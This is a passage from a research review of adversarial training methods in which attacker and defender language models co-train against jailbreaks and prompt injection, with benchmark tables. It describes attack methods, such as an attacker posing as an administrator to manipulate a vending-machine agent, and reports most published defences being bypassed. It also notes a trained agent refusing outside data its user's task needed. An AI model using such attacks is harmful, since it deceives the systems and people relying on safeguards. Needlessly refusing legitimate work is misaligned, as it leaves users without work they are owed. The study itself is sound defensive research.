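| Both | 75 | 65 | 54.1 | 65.7 |

Keeping a history for the defender only, as ARLAS does, added just five safe completions in 1,187 cases. Keeping histories for both sides added 28. Repeated evaluations of a single model typically vary by about one percentage point, or twelve cases, so only the gain of 28 stands out from that noise, and not by much.

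The effect on the attacker is clearer. Attackers that had practised against old defenders had success rates about five to eight points higher than those that had not. This counts against ARLAS's reasoning that old agents would only distract the attacker. The attacker trained with both histories was the strongest, although it learned from fewer tasks than the one trained with none. However, the amount of training differs between rows, so the table does not separate its effect from the effect of a history.

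Judging by the training logs, old attacks seem to have been a threat for part of the run. In the first third, stored attackers had a success rate against the newest defender 1.8 points higher than the newest attacker's. In the last third, the newest attacker's rate was 7.6 points higher. Tasks and opponents changed during the run, so these figures describe one run and do not establish a cause.

### What the supervised fine-tuning added

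Most of the improvement came after co-training. The team ran the stored attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while these models carried out the training tasks. They kept the record of a task only if automatic checks confirmed that the model had finished it and the attack had failed, and they rejected records with tool errors or much repetition. They then trained the co-trained defender to imitate the 5,760 resulting demonstrations, 853 of which came from tasks where no injection was triggered. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 0.2% (8 of 3,561 attempts).

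A success rate that low raises the question of whether co-training was needed at all. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four versions of the defender. Two started fine-tuning from the untrained model and two from the co-trained one. In each pair, one learned from demonstrations that stronger models gave while facing fixed attack templates, and the other from demonstrations they gave while facing the stored attackers. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the stronger models, the number of demonstrations and the length of training. The last column of the table counts a case as lost if any of eight attempts by four stored attackers succeeded.

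| Starting model | Attacks in the demonstrations | Attack success rate (%) | Safe completion (%) | Success within eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Untrained | Stored attackers | 6.0 | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 |
| Co-trained | Stored attackers | 0.3 | 75.4 | 5.0 |

Starting from the co-trained model raised safe completion by 8.4 points when the demonstrations came from the stored attackers. Using demonstrations from the stored attackers instead of templates raised it by 10.4 points when the starting point was the co-trained model. Making both changes raised it by 2.4 points more than the sum of the gains from making each change alone.

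But even the first row, which uses neither ingredient, has a lower attack success rate (15.0%) than co-training with both histories did before fine-tuning (25.8%). Imitating a stronger model under simple attacks helped this defender more than the entire co-training stage.

The stronger models probably account for much of this. GLM-5.2 produced 4,662 of the 5,760 demonstrations, and the test attacker succeeded against it in only 5 of 1,186 cases. The small defender may largely have copied GLM-5.2's existing robustness. A developer trying to protect its best model has no stronger model to supply such demonstrations.

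The experiment also doesn't show whether the population mattered, because it compares a co-trained model with an untrained one, and learned attackers with templates. Isolating the population's effect would require comparing stored attackers with the newest attacker alone, or comparing models co-trained with and without histories.

### Tests with other attackers

The test attacker came from the same co-training run as the attackers behind the demonstrations, so the 0.2% may reflect the defence's familiarity with similar attacks. In further tests by Zhang and colleagues, the eight attempts in the table above broke 59 of the 1,187 cases, whereas the first attempt had broken three. Repeating an equally weak attack eight times would have broken fewer, so testing against a single attacker made the defence look stronger than it was.

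The team also froze the finished defender and trained the attacker further. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36% and never exceeded 0.59%. This is encouraging, but an attacker that almost never succeeds is rarely rewarded, so it has little to learn from. The team had prepared its original attacker with successful examples to avoid this problem. The low success rate could therefore mean either that the defender is robust or that the attacker was stuck.

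AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, is a more independent test. GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training, wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once. It succeeded in 37.4% of cases against the untrained defender, 15.8% after co-training, and 14.1% after the supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had removed nearly all of the familiar attacker's successes, but it removed only about a tenth of GPT-5.4's, though safe completion rose from 70.4% to 77.1%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with prepared injections, the fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate much more, from 17.4% to 2.0% on the stronger set.

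The gains were uneven across tasks. Under one standard attack template, safe completion on travel tasks dropped from 82.1% after co-training to 67.1% after fine-tuning. The attack success rate stayed at 2.9%, so the drop came from the model leaving more tasks unfinished.

### One attacker against many defenders

In GPT-Red, the defenders form the population. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and trained them at the same time as the attacker, which starts from GPT-5.5.

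In each training episode, the program picks a task, a defender and the part of the defender's input that the attacker may change, such as one search result or one file. The attacker can send drafts to that defender and read its responses before submitting a final attack. The program then checks that the attack follows the rules, inserts it, and lets the defender continue. An invalid attack earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker's reward depends on whether the attack worked, and the defender's depends on whether it resisted the attack and finished the task. The method does not build a payoff table or compute an equilibrium.

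The population of defenders is meant to keep the attacks varied. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, particularly ones that resist different kinds of attack, rewards the attacker for finding each defender's weakness.

The table of three defences and three attacks from the first section shows why. Against d1 alone, the attacker would learn to use a3 every time. If training switches among d1, d2 and d3 and the attacker can probe its opponent first, its best strategy is to use a3 against d1, a1 against d2 and a2 against d3, which succeeds 90% of the time and keeps all three attacks in use. An attacker that could not tell the defences apart would succeed only half the time. GPT-Red's attacker learns to identify its opponent and choose accordingly, whereas the attacker in double oracle looks for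 one attack that does well against the whole mixture.

In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that succeeded on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always carry over, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. The test did not measure whether training on those attacks makes a model more robust.

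The team also tried training the attacker alone against a fixed defender. They report, without figures, that these attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. When both sides learned, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every stored version of the defender.

The team also trained a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender against three kinds of attacker, on tasks in which the attacker tries to make the model break its higher-priority instructions. The first attacker was a language model that followed a prompt and did not learn, the second was the same kind of model but could try out its attacks on the defender, and the third learned alongside the defender. Training against the third gave the fastest improvement and the highest final robustness on held-out tests. This is good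 evidence for letting the attacker learn, but the comparison does not vary the number of defenders.

### The results for GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues describe their full run as the largest published safety training run. It used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, also did well outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 competition on hidden instructions, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it did better than both GPT-5.5 and the human competitors. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had one attempt and no access to the target, and better than them when it could test its attacks first. On ten held-out data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also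 manipulated a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut a product's price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the ordinary reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2. To test GPT-5.6 on harder attacks than it had trained on, the team ranked a collection of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all coding tasks in which the model works with files and tools.

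On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% on the best set. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded, continuing a steady fall since GPT-5.3. None of the competition's human-written attacks succeeded, apart from one that the automatic grader had misjudged. The largest improvement was against text that imitates the model's own reasoning, where resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

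These figures show that GPT-5.6 is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but not how much of the change GPT-Red caused. Successive models differ in many ways besides their safety training. GPT-Red also supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so a different kind of attacker might do better. The human-written attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but their writers targeted other models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

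The comparisons also do not show how much the population of defenders contributed to the final robustness. To measure that, the team would have to train one attacker against a single defender and another against many, using the same amount of computation for each, and then harden a separate copy of the same model with each attacker's attacks. This test matters because each additional defender leaves less computation for training against the others. An attacker trained for longer against one strong defender might find fewer but better kinds of attack.

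## Training against the current opponent: attacker and defender learning together

Researchers who favour co-training would rather use computation to train against the current opponent than against stored ones. They blame the weaknesses of ordinary red-teaming on long, separate training phases in which one side is fixed while the other learns. If both sides instead update in small steps, each against the other's latest behaviour, neither has time to specialise against an outdated opponent. This method needs no payoff table, equilibrium solver or archive of past opponents.

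### From long rounds to small steps

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming; Ge and co-workers, 2023) is an early example of red-teaming and patching in separate phases, using supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues object that within each phase, one side trains against a fixed opponent. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 successful attacks and fine-tunes the defender on them. After the first thousand, the defender may already resist the pattern that most of them share, but the other nine thousand still come from an attacker that hasn't adapted to the change. In its own phase, the attacker can likewise learn a trick that works only on the frozen defender.

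In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025), Zheng, Guo and colleagues criticise MART because supervised fine-tuning makes it hard to keep attacker and defender evenly matched. Their method, GPO, instead trains both models by reinforcement learning, alternating 200 steps for the defender with 400 for the attacker. A classifier estimates how safe each answer is. The defender is trained to raise that estimate and the attacker to lower it. The attacker also gets a bonus for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. A penalty on large changes keeps each new version close to the one before.

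### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam trains the attacker and defender together rather than in separate phases. One language model plays both roles, and every training batch contains games it has just played against itself.

Each game starts from a seed prompt. The team drew 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a public collection, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones that look similar. The model first acts as attacker and rewrites the seed, aiming to make a harmful request harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious while staying harmless. It then acts as defender and answers the rewritten prompt. In each role it reasons before writing, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

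WildGuard, a separate classifier, then labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from the game is the negative of the defender's. If each part is worth one point, refusing everything earns 2 points on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, an average of 1, whereas always choosing correctly earns 2. The harmless seeds therefore make refusing everything a poor strategy. A drawback is that a safe, useful answer to a harmful prompt, such as general information about the danger, earns 0 unless the classifier counts it as a refusal.

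Two further rewards keep the games usable. Both roles gain points for separating private reasoning from the public answer, and the attacker gains points for keeping the seed's original intent. The team found it critical to rescale rewards separately for each role, because the two roles' rewards push the same parameters in opposite directions.

They trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. The 14 benchmarks comprise 11 fixed sets of prompts and three attack programs that adapt to the model. On the tests of harmful requests, the four models with ordinary safety training improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to their starting scores. The headline improvement of up to 95% matches the standard Llama's result on undisguised harmful requests, where its failure rate fell from 6.3%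 to 0.3%, so it already refused most of them before this training. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the same model's failure rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%.

Attacks over several turns remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans the conversation, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against the untrained Qwen models and 62% to 80% of the time against the trained ones. The training games had only one turn, which may explain the smaller gain.

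To test whether learning together helps, the team also trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as a defender alone, against a fixed set of attacks. Some versions also included imitation training on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its conversational quality. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on three sets of harmful prompts. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks that people wrote. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to an ordinary request over GPT-4o's.

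| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Preferred over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Defender alone | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Defender alone, with imitation | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 38.1 |

Self-play without imitation produced the safest model but made its ordinary answers much worse. Imitation restored their quality but removed part of the safety gain, including all of the advantage on DAN. The fair comparison for a product is between the last two rows, where self-play helps clearly on WildJailbreak and slightly on HarmBench. Without the imitation stage, self-play took 44% to 48% more time than training the defender alone.

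According to GPT-4o's classification, an attacker trained alone against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's prompts. This is evidence that a changing defender keeps attacks varied, at least in this system.

### Separate models and other rewards

Later teams kept the small steps but changed most other parts of the method. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) and *MAGIC* both use separate models for the attacker and the defender. The first argues that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is therefore an unsafe defender. *MAGIC* gives a different reason, that the opposing goals of the two roles pull shared parameters in opposite directions.

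A separate attacker must first learn to attack, since safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks. MAGIC's attacker starts by imitating examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. MAGIC then trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns. This returns to training in phases, so MAGIC's argument for co-training depends on the phases being short enough.

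AdvGame, from Paulus and colleagues, also changes the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, an attacker wins whenever the defender's answer is bad in any way, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is easy and teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a compliant answer when the seed is harmful and a deflection when the seed is harmless. A deflection is a safe answer on a related subject in place of the one requested. The defender is rewarded for the reverse. Gibberish meets neither side's goal, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

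AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons. The team expected a language model to be better at choosing between two answers than at putting a number on one. The defender therefore writes two answers to each attack $x$, the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

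Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fraction measures how much more strongly $\pi_\theta$ favours the winner than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and the loss falls as the fraction grows. The attacker learns from pairs of attacks using the same formula.

The third system, AdvGRPO, gives the attacker more feedback. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that an attacker rewarded only for the defender's answer learns nothing about its own prompt. They had GPT-4.1 also grade each prompt for coherence and for keeping to its objective and assigned strategy, and in conversations they rewarded every turn. AdvGRPO rescales each reward by its own mean and spread before combining them, because in a simple sum a reward that varies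 between 0 and 1 would swamp one that varies between 0.80 and 0.84.

AdvGRPO also trains its attacker with a curriculum. The attacker first trains alone on single prompts against GPT-4.1, and can then learn to attack over up to five turns, reading each reply before it writes again. At 14 billion parameters, the multi-turn attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 90% and 91% of cases on two benchmarks. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded in only 11% to 14%, so willingness to write attacks was not enough to make them work. Co-training starts from one of these trained attackers. All the defenders with reported results trained against single-turn attackers, so the multi-turn stage has not yet been shown to improve defence.

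All three teams compare their methods with Self-RedTeam on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that each paper reports on WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

| Paper on | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 | 48.9 | – |
| MAGIC | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 85.9 | 41.1 | 31.7 |
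| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 85.9 | 41.1 | 21.2 |

The untrained model is the same in every row, yet its score ranges from about 70% to 86%. The papers use different judges and test settings, so figures are comparable only within a row. In the AdvGRPO rows, even those are not comparable, because Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the Self-RedTeam figure from the AdvGame paper. Their claim of better compliance with harmless requests also relies on a figure copied from that paper. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they report 95.6% for their defender with the smaller attacker and 81.2% for AdvGame's. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in their own test and 82.4% in the AdvGame paper, so both methods left compliance almost unchanged.

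MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam also depends on the judge. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that rewarded MAGIC during training, also scored the WildJailbreak test, whereas Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. The lead was smaller with GPT-4o as judge and attacks that adapt to each defender. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a failed prompt, succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam.

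AdvGame's lead held up better under adaptive attack by PAIR, which succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame's defender and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's. Against GCG, which searches for character strings that need not be readable, the two Qwen defenders did about equally well, with attack success rates of 25.3% and 23.4%. Paulus and colleagues deliberately train only on readable attacks and would leave the others to filters. Their results for Llama were also weaker. The DAN prompts still worked 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam, and the model complied with only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

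### Co-training for agents that use tools

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) extended co-training to agents that use tools. Its attacker writes a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return, and can hide malicious content in any of them. In earlier work such as ARLAS, the attacker could change only text in web pages within a given task.

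The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3-8B. The defender attempts each task several times, and each attempt receives +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for finishing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

This reward can favour useless tasks. Suppose the defender fails completely on all four attempts at task A, scoring −2 each time, and on task B scores +2 twice and −2 twice. The attacker's reward is 2 for A and 0 for B. But the defender's learning rule compares attempts at the same task with one another, so it can learn only from B, where some attempts were better than others. AgentSafeEvo therefore multiplies each task's influence on both models by

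$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar\sigma}{\max_{j}|\sigma_{j} - \bar\sigma|},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on task $i$, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these deviations over the tasks that came from the same seed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If A and B are the only two tasks and $\lambda = 0.5$, task A gets a weight of 0.5 and task B a weight of 1.5.

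On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of agent tasks with safety hazards, the attack success rate fell from 49.1% before training to 17.8% after. The defender also improved at ordinary tool use, and its accuracy on ToolHop, whose questions need several tools in sequence, rose from 21.8% to 48.0%. Weighting tasks only for the attacker lowered the attack success rate further, to 14.1%, but the resulting agent did worse on ToolHop and on a planning benchmark.

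The attacker also improved. On 100 held-out seeds, it succeeded against the untrained model 55.8% of the time before co-training and 92.6% afterwards. The final defender lowered the final attacker's success rate substantially, but only to 49.8%. Co-training also raised the attacker's success rate against models it had not trained against, from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5.

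### How much the learning attacker contributes

If both sides must learn together, a defender should end up worse when its attacker stops learning. Five of the papers tested this in some form. GPO and Self-RedTeam compared a learning attacker with a fixed set of prompts, and the other three compared one with a frozen attacker, which still wrote new attacks but no longer improved. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. It leaves out GPO's diversity bonus and AgentSafeEvo's task weights so that only the attacker's learning differs within a row. The Self-RedTeam results are for the version with imitation.

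| System | Test | Attacker does not learn | Attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Anthropic's red-team prompts | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| MAGIC | WildJailbreak | 12.7 | 19.8 |
| AdvGame | WildJailbreak | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| AgentSafeEvo | Agent-SafetyBench | 31.0 | 22.9 |

Training against a learning attacker produced a safer defender in four of the five systems, though the margin in GPO was small. But in Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AgentSafeEvo, training without a learning attacker produced between 64% and 87% of the total reduction from the untrained model. The tests consist of prepared cases that do not adapt to the defender, so training against a learning attacker might help more against an opponent who does adapt.

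MAGIC is the exception, and its other results show why. The defender trained against a frozen attacker refused more requests of all kinds. It complied with 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the co-trained defender, and a judge preferred its ordinary answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 23.5% of the time, compared with 33.2%. Co-training in MAGIC therefore produced a more useful but less strict defender, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wants.

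Other design choices often mattered more than the attacker's learning. In GPO, the attacker's learning cut the attack success rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the diversity bonus cut it by another 4.7, to 4.5%. In AdvGame, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6% with a frozen attacker and 30.8% with a judge that scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker's starting strength also matters. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because stopping weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The rate on WildJailbreak then averaged 32.1% over three training runs, compared with 21.8% with a pre-trained attacker. The 32.1% average is uncertain because the rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

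AdvGRPO's attacker also settled on a narrow set of framings although its defender kept learning, and two published remedies did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' result on variety therefore shows that a learning defender prevented this collapse in Self-RedTeam, but not that it does so in general. The two systems differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the opposite outcomes.

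### Old opponents by other routes

If delay were the main problem, the shortest delay should work best. Bullwinkel and colleagues incidentally tested this by switching between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten. The attack success rate rose from 22.9% to 28.2% on DAN and from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench, and hardly changed on the other two safety tests. Runs with different random seeds varied by about as much, so the result does not show that shorter phases hurt, though it is some evidence against the idea that shorter is always better.

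AdvGame gives a stronger hint that older opponents help. The method generates attacks and answers with averaged copies of the two models, whose parameters blend recent versions. When the team used the newest versions instead, the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench, the largest effect of any change they tried. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model in direct training overfits to recent changes, which is similar to the argument for storing past opponents. But an averaged copy is still a single model, and it may help just by making each model's learning steadier. How far back the average reaches is also unclear. The paper gives a "decay rate" of 0.95, which usually means that each step keeps 95% of the old average, so the average spans roughly the last twenty steps. But the paper's formula, read literally, puts 95% of the weight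 on the newest version.

The theory behind GPO leans further towards keeping the past. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the two models are from equilibrium after $T$ rounds:

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \hat\mu_T) - \min_{\mu'} J(\hat\pi_T, \mu') \le O(T^{-1/2}),$$

where $J$ is the defender's reward, including the diversity term. The left side corresponds to the gap $u - \ell$ in double oracle. The proof assumes that each round finds an exact optimum of its training objective. More importantly, $\hat\pi_T$ and $\hat\mu_T$ are averages over all the defenders and all the attackers from the $T$ rounds. To play the average defender, a developer would have to store every version and draw one at random for each request, much as in fictitious play. The practical algorithm returns the last version only, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

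In Safety Self-Play, one model again plays both roles, but it also replays past cases so that the defender practises on attacks from earlier in training. These cases are text, which takes up almost no storage, unlike CoER's frozen models. In the example with three attacks, replaying old instances of a1 while the defender learns to stop a3 could prevent the forgetting that starts the cycle.

A stored prompt is a weaker opponent than a stored attacker, though, because the attacker that produced a1 can write a new version of it for any task, and one that sees the defender's replies can adjust to them. A defender might learn to recognise the stored wordings and do very well on the replayed cases, but still fail against a fresh attack of the same kind. Replay therefore substitutes for a population only to the extent that the stored cases cover the kinds of attack that matter.

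### Missing comparisons with a population

The next table lists what each team compared its defender with in its main experiments, apart from the untrained model.

| System | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| GPO | Supervised fine-tuning, paraphrased prompts, reinforcement learning on fixed prompts |
| Self-RedTeam | Defender trained alone, two other published safety-training methods |
| MAGIC | Self-RedTeam, two defences that act when the model answers, frozen attacker |
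| AdvGame | Self-RedTeam, frozen attacker, changes to the judge and learning rule |
| AdvGRPO | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, removal of single components |
| AgentSafeEvo | Marking of untrusted text, a detector of injections, frozen attacker |

None of these is a defender trained against stored opponents. The AgentSafeEvo paper describes ARLAS, which keeps every earlier attacker, but the paper does not test against it. These papers show that training against a learning attacker usually works better than training against a fixed one, but not whether adding stored earlier attackers would improve the results further. The most direct evidence on that question is still the small gains that ARLAS and CoER showed from their stored opponents.

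The missing experiment would need only modest computation by the standards of this field. AdvGame trained for at most 48 hours on 16 GPUs, and drawing a quarter of its attacks from saved copies of the attacker would need little extra code. The two versions would have to use the same total computation and several random seeds, since AdvGRPO's results varied by five points or more between runs on some tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training against a diverse pool of defenders may make attacks transfer better and defenders more robust, but they have not tried it.

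## Putting the strength and variety of attacks first

GPO's diversity bonus and CoER's supervised fine-tuning both improved the defender more than the learning attacker did. These results are consistent with the view that a defender becomes robust when its training covers the kinds of attack it will later meet, and that the weights on its opponents matter much less.

Suppose the table of three defences and three attacks omits an attack, a4, which nobody has found yet and which succeeds 95% of the time against d1, d2 and d3. The equal mixture of defences still limits the known attacks to a 50% success rate, but an attacker who finds a4 succeeds 95% of the time, whatever weights the defender chooses. Only a new defence can lower that rate, and training is unlikely to produce one unless the training attacks include a4 or something close to it. Double oracle also depends on finding a4, since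 its guarantee assumes an attack oracle that always finds a better attack if one exists. The disagreement is about how to divide computation, and on this view most of it should go into the search for attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) provide the best evidence that defences fail for lack of coverage. They attacked each of twelve published defences with the method they thought most likely to break it, choosing from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, and human attackers. The table gives the success rates of their automated attacks.

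| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text in the prompt | over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | over 90 |
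| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden test on incoming text | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95 |

By contrast, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. The benchmark's prepared attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The 95% success rate against MELON is for an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, but the search reached 76% without that knowledge.

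Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign matter most here because their developers did train against attacks. The developers generated the attacks before training, using hand-written rules and some optimisation, and the models learned to resist those attacks but few others.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Comparing hundreds of people with one program favors the people, though a deployed model does face many people at once. A developer who relied on this search would have collected no successful attacks to train on in nearly a third of those scenarios.

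The rates show that the defences can be broken, but they do not measure how often ordinary attackers would break them. The team assumed large computing resources and did not study how few resources a successful attack would need. Its search could also read the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers cannot see. The rates are not comparable across defences, because each test followed the set-up in that defence's original paper.

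### Rewarding new strategies

If narrow training sets are the problem, a developer can try to gather broader ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first retested seven defences on AgentDojo with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over the defences, the success rate of the most effective attack rose from 21.7% with prepared attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that rise comes from the choice of test cases, since the prepared attacks ran on all 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them.

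The team blames the fact that most defences judge whether a retrieved text looks like an injection, which an attacker can change, and that training sets contain too few strategies. A learning attacker does not automatically add variety. When the team added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, most of those attacks followed just two templates. The resulting defender cut the average success rate of five held-out types of prepared attack from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one type rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A genetic search, which repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks, still succeeded in 40% of cases.

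The team's own defence, RETA, trains an attacker for 250 steps against a frozen copy of the undefended model and stores every attack that works. To keep the attacks varied, one language model describes the strategy behind each attack, such as disguising the planted instruction as part of the agent's workflow. The program condenses the descriptions of earlier successes into 32 recurring strategies and updates this list every 50 steps. Another model then gives each new attack a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully the known strategies explain it, and the attacker receives the bonus

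$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

A reworded old attack scores 5 and earns no bonus, while a completely unfamiliar strategy scores 1 and earns the full bonus.

The defender then trains on the stored attacks. Before each action, it must write down whether the latest text tries to redirect it, and whether its planned action follows from the user's request alone. The attacker cannot rewrite the user's request, so rewording an injection should help less. The defender earns separate rewards for resisting the attack, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

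An ablation on the Qwen model isolates the effect of the attack set. The last column gives the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Defender | Held-out prepared attacks (%) | Genetic search (%) | Clean tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.3 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Trained on prepared attacks | 26.0 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Trained on gathered attacks | 4.2 | 17.5 | 55.7 |
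| RETA: the same, with reasoning and separate rewards | 2.9 | 7.5 | 60.8 |

Replacing the prepared attacks with gathered ones cut the genetic search's success rate by 32.5 points. The reasoning and separate rewards cut it by another 10. With 40 cases, however, 7.5% is three successes and 17.5% is seven, so the smaller difference is uncertain. (The paper gives the same results on prepared attacks, to three digits, for a differently trained defender in its pilot study, so one of the two entries may be a mistake.)

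On the Qwen model, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against RETA, compared with 12.5% against MetaSecAlign. The gap was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where nine attacks in 240 runs succeeded against RETA and twelve against MetaSecAlign. RETA also completed fewer of the users' tasks in the adaptive tests on the Qwen model, 55.8% compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. Sometimes the RETA agent refused to use outside data that the user's task required. In other failures, it correctly identified the planted instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

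The evidence for the variety bonus itself is thinner. He et al. split two attack-gathering runs into five phases each and trained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks. With the bonus, a held-out attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20% over the five phases. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The final defenders from the two runs differ by only five percentage points.

### Does a stronger attacker give better training data?

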